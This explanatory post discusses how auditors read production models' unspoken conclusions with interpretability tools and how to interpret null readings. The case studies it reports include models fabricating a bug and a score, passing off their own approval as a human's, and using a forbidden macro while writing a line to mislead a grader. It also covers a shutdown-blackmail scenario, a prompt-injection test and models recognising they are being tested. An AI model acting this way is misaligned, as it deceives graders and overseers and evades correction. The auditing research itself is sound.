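Auditors of a production model have no planted trait to check their findings against. The most convincing audit of a production model is one where reading the model's unspoken conclusions led to a prediction that auditors could check elsewhere.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in another language. In one transcript, a distressed user wrote in English about drinking vodka at 3 a.m., and the model replied in Russian. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker before it reached the word "vodka". When the auditors changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. In four other transcripts, where the model had switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply well before the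 model used it and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples. The reading had pointed to the model's specific, mistaken conclusion about the user, and these examples plausibly explain it.

The J-lens would not have led them there as easily. When an automated auditor examined the Russian transcript with J-lens readouts from a single layer, it found no specifically Russian words before "vodka". The champagne test is some evidence that the J-lens missed something, but not that the longer descriptions were right in every detail.

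Another case shows how a reading can make a model's behaviour look more like planned deception than it is. Auditors gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. In what appears to be the same scenario, the J-lens returned "hiding" when the model called the tool and "secret" after the wrong result came back. "Hiding" appeared before there was anything to hide, and Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to instructions that described tool calls as private.

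The natural-language autoencoder's output mentioned deception only at the misreported answer. Its developers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported a simpler explanation, that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question and that this influenced its answer more than the tool's result did.

In a different test, Opus 4.6 failed to find a real bug in some software, so it inserted one and presented it as a discovery. The J-lens returned "panic" as the model changed course, then "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written anything about deception. This suggests that the model represented the bug as fake while inserting it, which would rule out an honest mistake. However, the transcript shows the model wavering between fabricating a bug and trying again to find a real one, so an auditor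 could have learned much of this from the text. In two similar cases, the J-lens returned words such as "manipulation" and "fraud" while the model falsified a score and while it passed off its own approval as a human's.

The prompt-injection case depends less on what the text already shows. A prompt injection is text planted in a model's input to manipulate the model. Opus 4.5 had searched for recent interpretability research, and an auditor returned invented search results in which Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and reported progress in the field that it had made up. The J-lens returned "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison" at a position inside the auditor's results.

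Nanda found this case very impressive because he would not have thought of that explanation on a first reading. The results were in fact fabricated, so the words also match something the auditors knew. But Gurnee and colleagues also claim that this recognition led the model to leave the results out. To test that, they would have needed to remove the relevant directions and see whether the model then mentioned the results.

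Anthropic also used natural-language autoencoders in its pre-deployment audit of Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model had to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The autoencoders' output described this as a trick to mislead a grader, though the model never mentioned such a trick in writing.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated a related behaviour in Opus 4.6. They asked it for an odd number, though a rule in its instructions rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then took the tool's description of an activation, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the difference between the two versions to alter the model's activations. This produced more odd answers than a random change did. The result supports the idea that the model was responding to the reward, but the behaviour depended on small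 details of the prompt and did not recur through Anthropic's public interface. Because the model and task were different, the experiment can't confirm the reading from Mythos Preview.

In all these accounts, the readings helped auditors explain behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to add checks for unspoken test awareness to future pre-deployment audits, which is a more modest use of the readings than deciding whether to release a model.

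### Removing the suspicion of a test

Researchers could use the blackmail scenario to test whether an unwritten conclusion changed a production model's behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. As Sonnet read about the affair, the J-lens returned "leverage" and "scandal". When Sonnet read about the shutdown, the lens returned "threat" and "survival", and just before Sonnet's reply it returned "murder" and "solution".

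Yet Sonnet attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, so an auditor who read "leverage" as a decision to blackmail would have been wrong every time. The words might show that Sonnet was considering blackmail, or only that it recognised the kind of story it was reading.

"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared early in the prompt. To test whether they mattered, Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens directions for 28 words and word fragments, including "scenario", "simulation" and "testing", at every token position in the middle layers. They ran each of six versions of the scenario 30 times with the directions and 30 times without.

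| | Unaltered | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet says the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Sonnet attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

If the removal had made no difference, the probability that all 13 attempts would occur in the altered runs would be about 1 in 10,000, although runs of the same scenario aren't fully independent. In most of the altered runs, Sonnet still refused because it considered blackmail wrong, so its good behaviour did not depend only on suspecting a test.

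Nanda is hesitant about this result because removing the directions also makes Sonnet less likely to write words such as "test". Once Sonnet has written that it is being tested, that sentence can influence everything it writes afterwards. The intervention might therefore work mainly by preventing Sonnet from writing that sentence, in which case the result would reveal little about a silent conclusion.

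He still expects some real effect, because the unaltered Sonnet never attempted blackmail, even in the roughly 52 runs where it did not mention a test. At the altered model's rate of 7%, about four of those runs should have ended in blackmail. The absence of any attempts suggests that Sonnet had silently recognised the test in at least some of them, though these runs may have differed from the others in some other way.

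Another weakness is that the researchers picked the words after looking at the readouts from the same six scenarios. They could have chosen the words using three scenarios and tested them on the other three. They also compared the altered Sonnet only with an unaltered one. Removing 28 unrelated directions would have shown how much of the effect came from general disruption.

A training experiment in the same paper has a better control. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles when asked, then tested it without asking for such reflection, by having it write a progress report from transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. On a scale where 1 is the most dishonest, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training, and words such as "honestly" and "ethical" became more prominent in its readouts. Removing 176 directions for words like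 these raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original Haiku's at 0.25, whereas general damage would probably have affected both models.

The word "fictional" also often ranked highly when Sonnet played a character other than Claude, so it need not mean "this is a test". An auditor who sees it in a staged scenario would have to work out whether it represents the situation as unreal or Sonnet's own reply as a performance.

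### From striking words to rates

Gurnee and colleagues scored many transcripts for test awareness by averaging the log-probabilities that the J-lens gave to "fictional" and "simulation", then subtracting the average for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar".

They compared this score with a natural-language autoencoder's labels at about 94,000 positions in audits of Opus 4.6. The autoencoder had flagged 198 of these positions as showing unspoken test awareness. In a sample containing all 198, a flagged position had a higher J-lens score than an unflagged one about 85% of the time.

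That accuracy wouldn't be enough to pick out individual positions. Suppose an auditor chose a cut-off that caught 80% of the flagged positions and wrongly selected 25% of the rest, which is roughly what to expect from a score this accurate. Across all 94,000 positions, the auditor would get more than 23,000 false alarms and about 160 hits, and even the hits would show only that the score agreed with another fallible tool.

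The score is more useful for comparing groups. It rose when researchers steered the model towards test awareness and fell when they steered it away. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the average score in all eleven sets of tests, and the drop was statistically significant in eight. Twelve of sixteen evaluations scored higher than real coding sessions, and ten scored higher than ordinary chats.

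Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran similar comparisons using their own tool. They applied it to 50 random positions in each transcript and counted the model as aware of a test if any of the tool's descriptions indicated one. Two of 50 real coding sessions met this standard, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. In ten of sixteen evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts met it, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing.

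The control sessions matter because checking 50 positions gives a tool 50 chances to make a mistake. With an independent error rate of 1% per position, it would wrongly flag about 40% of transcripts. The low rate of flags in real sessions shows that false flags weren't that common. But even 50 positions were too few for the blackmail scenario, where the tool detected awareness less often than the model stated it openly. The statement was only a small part of an answer thousands of tokens long, and the tool often detected nothing even at positions next to it.

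### How much did the auditors search?

The J-lens lists have up to 250 entries per token, so those for a 2,000-token transcript could contain half a million entries. An auditor who reads enough of them may well find "fake" somewhere. Finding it is stronger evidence if the auditor chose the word beforehand, or if it appears much less often in comparable transcripts where the model behaves well.

| Case | How the auditors chose what to look for | Where they looked | Comparison | Did a change to the prompt or activations support the reading? |
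|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model secret, J-lens | Two words that fit the known secret | Start of the answer | A model without the secret | Not tested |
| Coding cheat | A fixed list of deception words | Three places near the start of the answer | A version without the special training | Not tested |
| Language switching | By reading descriptions | Throughout five transcripts | Mentions of other languages | Yes: the reply stayed Russian without "vodka" |
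| Prompt injection | By reading the word lists | Selected positions | None | Not tested |
| Fabricated bug | By reading the word lists | Selected positions | None | Not tested |
| Blackmail | From readouts of the same scenarios | Every position | The unaltered model | Yes, but partly by changing what the model wrote |
| Test-awareness score | Two words, set against 100 others | Turn starts or random positions | Real conversations | Steering changed the score |

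Reading every position in a transcript is often impractical with tools that describe activations in sentences. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the published autoencoders write about 130 tokens to describe each activation. It cites a study in which Bowkis and Africa looked for cheating by reading only eight evenly spaced positions per transcript, a method that could easily miss a short conclusion between those positions.

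These tools also get details wrong. In tests on ordinary text, the natural-language autoencoder was more accurate about general themes than about names or quotations. Its true claims were also more likely than its false ones to recur at neighbouring positions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to repeated themes. This is sensible, but neighbouring activations have much in common, so similar descriptions of them are not independent findings.

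Newer versions may be more reliable. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, let the tool use several layers and positions at once and reduced the number of false claims. These changes improved results on tests that included detecting whether a hint had misled a model and whether a model had fabricated something without saying so. However, training the tool for longer sometimes made it worse at auditing.

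### Would the text have been enough?

Reading a model's activations is worth the effort only if the auditor learns something they wouldn't learn from the transcript and from asking the model a few questions. Many tests of activation-reading tools don't measure whether auditors learn anything extra.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) compared its tools with other methods, including some that used no activations, on four auditing tasks. But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can do well in such tests by reconstructing the surrounding text from an activation and answering from that. The auditor already has the text, so an oracle that works this way adds nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on the tests they use to track their tool's progress.

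In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an automated auditor assessed 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts. With the J-lens, it did about as well as with a natural-language autoencoder on four transcripts. It did worse on the other two, scoring 6.0 against 9.9 out of 10 on the Russian reply and 4.5 against 10.0 on the reward for even numbers. The reference answers came from work with natural-language autoencoders, which gave that tool an advantage. The auditor also had an activation tool in every condition, so the scores don't measure how well it would have done with the transcripts alone.

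An auditor can also test for test awareness by asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer activation readings: the model may work out its answer only when asked, as with the spider riddle, and a deceptive model might lie. Asking is still useful, because an auditor could ask about many transcripts and then read activations where the model denies having noticed a test but behaves differently when the prompt is more realistic.

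## What does it mean when nothing is decoded?

In the blackmail scenario, the natural-language autoencoder's output often didn't mention a test, even at positions next to a sentence where the model had written that it was being tested. A readout like this, with no relevant intermediate, is a null reading. An auditor who had only these readings might have concluded that the model didn't suspect a test.

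A null reading can mean that the model never formed an intermediate conclusion, or that it formed one and the tool missed it. To judge which is more likely, an auditor needs to know the tool's sensitivity, which is how often it detects a conclusion that is present.

### Right answers with no step behind them

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small model in which they could observe a correct null. They made up 2,000 entities and 200 relations and linked them in 40,000 single facts. They trained the eight-layer model from scratch on all of these facts and on 273,600 two-hop questions with their answers. They held back other two-hop questions that combined the same facts in new ways.

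The model soon answered nearly all of its training questions correctly, but its accuracy on the held-back questions started to rise only later, eventually reaching 100%. Early in training, the model had probably memorised the answer to each whole question, since it couldn't combine the same facts in a way it hadn't seen.

The logit lens results fit this explanation. At an early checkpoint, the final answer already had substantial probability, but the bridge entity had not clearly formed. At a later checkpoint, when the model had begun to answer new questions, the bridge was readable around layer 5 and the answer appeared in later layers. A model can therefore give the same correct answer with a readable bridge at one stage of its training and without one at another.

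The logit lens could have missed an early bridge that the model stored in an unusual form, but there is other evidence. Zhang and colleagues replaced the activation that should have held the bridge with the activation for the same entity from a different fact. If the model had a stable representation of the entity, it should still have answered correctly. Early in training it usually didn't, and the success rate rose along with accuracy on new questions. The model may have represented the bridge differently in each context early on, but if so, it couldn't use those representations to answer new questions, so memorisation seems the better explanation.

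Production models may also have memorised some of their two-hop answers. Balesni and colleagues call these "spurious successes". An auditor can check for them by asking questions that combine the same facts in ways people are unlikely to have written down. If the model knows the facts but can't answer the new questions, the null reading on the original question is probably correct. If it can answer them, the auditor still doesn't know how it answered the original.

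Even a correct null result may not be reassuring. If a model refuses harmful requests whenever certain clues are present, without ever concluding that it is being tested, its refusals are weak evidence of what it does when those clues are missing.

### Reading the wrong position or layer

A tool can miss an intermediate conclusion because the auditor applied it in the wrong place. When DeepSeek V3 added two atomic numbers over ten filler dots, Brauer and colleagues found the first number mostly at the first few dots and the second number further along. The sum appeared only in the last layers, just before the answer. An auditor who read only the first few dots would have missed the second number and the sum.

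The position where a number is easiest to read can also change. On another release of DeepSeek V3, stored at higher numerical precision, this position moved by up to four places for the second number. Without filler, both numbers were only weakly readable, although the model presumably still had to recall them.

A model doing two tasks at once may represent them at different positions. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits and working out 3² − 2. In one example, words for fruit appeared in the J-lens readout at the "ook" of "crookedly", and the answer to the sum appeared at "on", so an auditor who read only "ook" would have found no sign of arithmetic. At positions where one of the two tasks appeared in the top ten words, the other did too only 9% of the time, compared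 with 29% in a control that paired readings from separate prompts.

Reading every position didn't fully solve the problem. When the sum was Sonnet's only silent task, its answer reached the top five somewhere in the response in 95% of trials, but this fell to 72% when Sonnet also had to think about something else. Sonnet may have failed to do the sum in some of the trials where the answer never reached the top five, in which case those null readings were correct.

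What is decoded may also depend on the type of token. The oracle lens, which describes activations in short phrases, mostly predicted upcoming text when Gurnee and colleagues used it on Haiku 4.5. At full stops, line breaks and the tags that close a message, its phrases more often described the situation. For example, at the timestamp of an email about the assistant's planned shutdown, one phrase was "This would be equivalent to my own deletion". These examples are only illustrative, but they suggest that an auditor who samples positions at random could miss the most useful ones.

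The J-lens returns mostly noise in Sonnet's early layers. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words, or contain such content in a form that the lens can't read. The R-lens found intermediates in the early layers of other models, so the noise is probably due at least partly to the J-lens itself.

Some readouts in later layers are also hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes found top-ranked words they couldn't make sense of, which might have been noise or real content they failed to recognise. An auditor should record such a readout as unreadable rather than as evidence that the model had reached no conclusion.

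### Concepts with long names

To measure how often the J-lens misses names that take several tokens, Gurnee and colleagues wrote 126 multi-hop questions whose intermediates were one to four tokens long. The J-lens usually found the single-token intermediates, but its success rate fell sharply as the names got longer. Averaging the scores of a name's tokens didn't help. The template lens did about equally well at every length.

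Swaps followed the same pattern. When the researchers asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, the model answered "Russian". Swapping the template direction for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the answer to "German", but swapping the J-lens directions for the first fragments of their names, "tch" and "beeth", did not. The model was using a representation of the composer, but the J-lens had no single direction for him.

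The template lens can also miss words that are on its list. In a test at the final layer, using transcripts where the model's next word was on the list, the lens ranked that word in its top ten only 67% of the time.

### Content outside the vocabulary directions

The J-space accounts for at most about 10% of the variance in Sonnet's activations, but much of the rest seems to be bookkeeping, so the J-lens doesn't necessarily miss 90% of the model's conclusions. Gurnee and colleagues compared the J-space with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Excluding features that only promote the next word, they found that at most about 15% were closely aligned with the J-space. The features outside it included one for the variable in a loop that counts down and one for the first digit of a page range in a citation. The 15% is a rough figure because sparse autoencoders divide up activations imperfectly.

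An auditor could want some of the information that lies outside the J-space. The researchers built a probe for the past tense and removed its J-space component. A sentence in the past tense raised the remaining probe's score by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the J-lens list. Sonnet had clearly represented the tense, but an auditor using only the J-lens would have got a null reading.

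Other properties of a text gave similar results. Sonnet continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", and matched the tone and formality of other passages. The names of these properties appeared at few or no positions in the passages as Sonnet wrote these continuations, but at several when the researchers asked it to name the property.

A null J-lens reading is stronger evidence that a concept is absent when the model is about to report the concept than when it only needs to write text that fits. In another experiment, Sonnet had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers split each concept's representation into a part inside the J-space and a much larger part outside it. Swapping the inside part for another concept's put that concept in the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the outside part did so in only 5%.

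### Counting characters without naming a number

The line-wrapping task is the clearest example of a tool missing information that a model uses. Sonnet 4.5 kept to a fixed line width while no number appeared in the J-lens readout. The full experiment covered eleven passages and had three tasks: continuing the passage, reporting the number of characters in a line, and giving only the first letter of that number. In the third task, Sonnet needed the count but never wrote it.

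The researchers also repeated each task while swapping values in the forties for values in the sixties. One passage gave these results:

| Task | Positions with a number in the readout | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | None | Line breaks at about the right column | No change |
| Give the number of characters | 20 | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of the number | More than 20 | F | S |

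The pattern was similar across the eleven passages. Sonnet did all three tasks correctly on nearly every trial. Numbers almost never appeared in the readouts when Sonnet was continuing the text, but were common when it had to report the count or work out the first letter of the count. The swap reliably changed the answers to the questions but did not move the line breaks.

Sonnet must keep some track of a line's length to break it at the right column, and earlier research found that language models represent the number of characters in a line. The researchers counted a number as present only if it ranked in the top three, so they could have missed one that ranked lower. But if the line breaks had depended on a lower-ranked number, the swap should have moved them, just as it changed the answers to the questions. So the information Sonnet used to place the breaks was probably somewhere other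 than the J-lens directions for numbers.

Gurnee and colleagues attribute this to routine processing, but acknowledge that they can't predict whether a model will use the J-space for any given task. An auditor therefore can't know in advance whether a harmful behaviour would show up in the J-lens.

Asking the model to count doesn't guarantee a good reading either. In a related experiment, the researchers tried several instructions to get Opus 4.5 to keep a silent count of the characters in each line. Depending on the wording, between 14% and 56% of the numbers at the top of the J-lens readouts matched the true width.

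### Why number words are a weak spot

The J-lens also did badly with number words when the researchers swapped one named item, such as a country, for another. They asked four types of question about each of four categories. Only 76 of the 192 swaps succeeded, and the results depended heavily on the category:

| Category | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Countries | 42 of 48 |
| Months and animals together | 34 of 96 |
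| Number words | 0 of 48 |

Number words were also weakly aligned with their J-lens directions, which would make a readout more likely to miss them. Even when a swap failed, the answer for the replacement number often appeared lower in Sonnet's ranking, so the failures don't show that Sonnet wasn't using the original number.

The J-lens can sometimes work on numbers, since swapping values in the line-length experiment changed Sonnet's answers. It may have worked there because of the task, or because the values were two-digit numbers instead of words such as "three". An auditor who had tested the J-lens only on countries would still have greatly overestimated how well it handles number words.

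### How much a null reading should change an auditor's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a null reading should lower the probability of a hidden step. Let p be the probability that the auditor gave to a hidden step before the reading. Let s be the tool's sensitivity, and let f be its false-alarm rate, which is how often it reports a step when there is none. After a null reading, the probability is

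P(hidden step | null) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Assume p is 30% and f is 1%. Out of 1,000 runs, 300 contain a hidden step and 700 don't. The tool correctly returns nothing in 693 of the 700 and raises a false alarm in 7. If its sensitivity is 85%, it finds 255 of the hidden steps and misses 45. Of the 738 null readings, 45, or about 6%, come from runs with a hidden step.

| Sensitivity | Hidden steps missed | Probability of a hidden step after a null | Probability after a positive reading |
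|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 45 of 300 | 6% | 97% |
| 35% | 195 of 300 | 22% | 94% |
| 0% | 300 of 300 | 30% | 0% |

The sensitivities of 85% and 35% are close to the highest and lowest rates at which Brauer and colleagues' pipeline recovered hidden values without a judge model. At 85%, a null result is strong evidence of absence, but at 35% it lowers the probability only from 30% to 22%. If the tool can't detect this kind of step at all, a null result doesn't change the probability.

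A positive reading is almost as convincing at 35% sensitivity as at 85%, because false alarms are rare in both cases. People can therefore come to trust a low-sensitivity tool because of the conclusions it finds, even though its null readings are almost no evidence that a conclusion is absent.

The false-alarm rate has little effect on how strongly a null result counts against a hidden step. At 85% sensitivity, raising the rate from 1% to 10% raises the probability of a hidden step after a null from 6% to only 7%. An auditor who wants to rule out a hidden step can therefore use a looser cut-off, such as the top 100 words instead of the top ten. This will produce more false alarms to investigate, but a null will be stronger evidence if the looser cut-off catches more of the real cases.

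The result also depends on the starting probability. If the auditor had started at 5%, a null result from a tool with 35% sensitivity would lower it to about 3%. That might look reassuring in a report, but most of the reassurance would come from the auditor's initial assumption.

Recovery rates are also imperfect estimates of sensitivity. The rates Brauer and colleagues report depend on the assumption that the models formed the expected values whenever they answered correctly. If a model had memorised some of the answers, it could have skipped the steps the pipeline was looking for, and the recovery rate would be lower than the true sensitivity. If the pipeline sometimes returned the right number for an unrelated reason, the rate would be too high.

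### Why rates from facts don't apply to hidden intentions

An auditor can't rule out a hidden intention by putting a sensitivity measured on facts into the formula, because sensitivity depends on the tool, how it is used, and the kind of conclusion it is used on. The contrast between countries and number words shows how much results can vary even among simple facts about named things.

Researchers also choose facts that make good tests. Gurnee and colleagues favoured single-token intermediates and tried to swap an intermediate only after confirming that the J-lens showed it. These choices make sense for studying how a model uses a step, but they exclude many of the conclusions that a tool is most likely to miss.

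There may be no single word for an intention, and the auditor may not know which part of a long transcript to read. A tool that works well on bridge entities can still fail on a hidden objective, as the logit lens did when it missed "reward" and "bias" in the model with the reward-model secret. Training pressure could also make a model's activations harder to read.

Without a list of a production model's real intentions, an auditor can't directly measure what share of them the tool detects. The best substitute is to test the tool on cases that resemble the misbehaviour the auditor wants to catch, much as Balesni and colleagues recommend for monitoring written reasoning.

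### Testing the tool on planted conclusions

Decoding nothing is stronger evidence that no such conclusion is there if the auditor has shown that the tool can find similar conclusions in the same model. The auditor can test this by planting some, for example with prompts that lead the model to a known conclusion it doesn't write down, and counting how many the tool detects.

How the auditor plants the conclusion matters. Adding the J-lens direction for "lightning" to an activation and then looking for "lightning" with the J-lens would prove little, because the lens reads that same direction. A more natural method is to tell the model what to think about. When the researchers told Sonnet to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied an unrelated sentence, "orange" ranked first in the J-lens readout across a range of layers. But a concept appeared almost as often when the prompt only mentioned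 it as when the prompt told the model to focus on it. This test might therefore show only that the tool can detect words from the prompt.

A planted case would be better if it implied the conclusion without naming it. For example, one of the researchers' sentences implies France by describing a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up a famous iron tower. To plant the conclusion "this is a test", an auditor could add small inconsistencies to a realistic scenario and avoid words such as "fictional" and "simulation". The planted cases should also match the real audit in length and in how much else the model has to do, since a second task made Sonnet's arithmetic harder to find.

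The auditor then has to confirm that the model reached the planted conclusion. If it didn't, the tool would be right to find nothing but would appear to have missed something. Changes in the model's behaviour can provide some evidence, and so can asking the model about the conclusion in a separate run. Models trained to have a hidden trait need the same check, such as the six AuditBench models that did not reliably show theirs.

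The auditor should choose the words, layers, positions and cut-off before looking at the cases used to measure sensitivity. Choosing them afterwards would make the tool look more sensitive than it is.

Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. If the tool misses a share m of conclusions of this kind, the probability that it finds all 50 planted cases is

(1 − m)⁵⁰

A tool with a 5.8% miss rate would find all 50 planted cases about 5% of the time, so finding all 50 puts the 95% upper bound on the miss rate at about 6%. With the same 30% starting probability and 1% false-alarm rate as before, a miss rate of 5.8% would leave about a 2.5% chance of a hidden step when the tool finds nothing. If the tool finds 45 of the 50, the upper bound rises to about 20%. To get the bound below 1%, the auditor would need about 300 planted cases with no misses.

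These bounds assume the cases are independent. Fifty rewordings of one scenario would give much less evidence than fifty different scenarios. The bounds also apply only to conclusions like the planted ones. Finding fifty planted suspicions of being tested wouldn't put any limit on how often the tool misses a plan to steal money.

### Using several tools and changing the activations

A second tool helps most if it has different weaknesses from the first. Suppose two tools each have 35% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate. If their errors are independent and neither tool detects a hidden step, the probability that there is one falls from 30% to about 16%. If they always miss the same cases and raise the same false alarms, it falls only to 22%, the same as with one tool.

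The J-lens and the logit lens may often miss the same cases, since they performed almost identically on DeepSeek V3. Adding the template lens could help with long names, and adding a probe could help with a property such as tense. To check how much each tool adds, the auditor can run all of them on the planted cases and count the conclusions that every tool missed.

An intervention can show that an activation matters even when no tool can put its content into words. It can also support a null reading, where a tool decodes nothing. When Brauer and colleagues transplanted activations between questions, most of the effect came from the filler positions where a number was readable, so the null readings at the other positions were mostly right.

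An auditor could try something similar with a staged scenario and a more realistic version of it. If the J-lens shows no sign of test awareness in either, the auditor can copy activations from the realistic version into the staged one, at the positions where test awareness might be represented, and check whether the model behaves differently. If it does, the activations differ in a way that affects behaviour and that the J-lens did not show. That difference might not be test awareness, because the prompts also differ in other ways.

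If the behaviour stays the same, the null result becomes more credible, but the model might still have worked out that it was being tested from parts of the prompt that the auditor didn't change. The auditor should therefore try the same transplant on planted cases where test awareness is known to affect the model's behaviour. If the transplant doesn't change the behaviour in those cases either, its failure in the real case is almost no evidence about whether the model had noticed the test.
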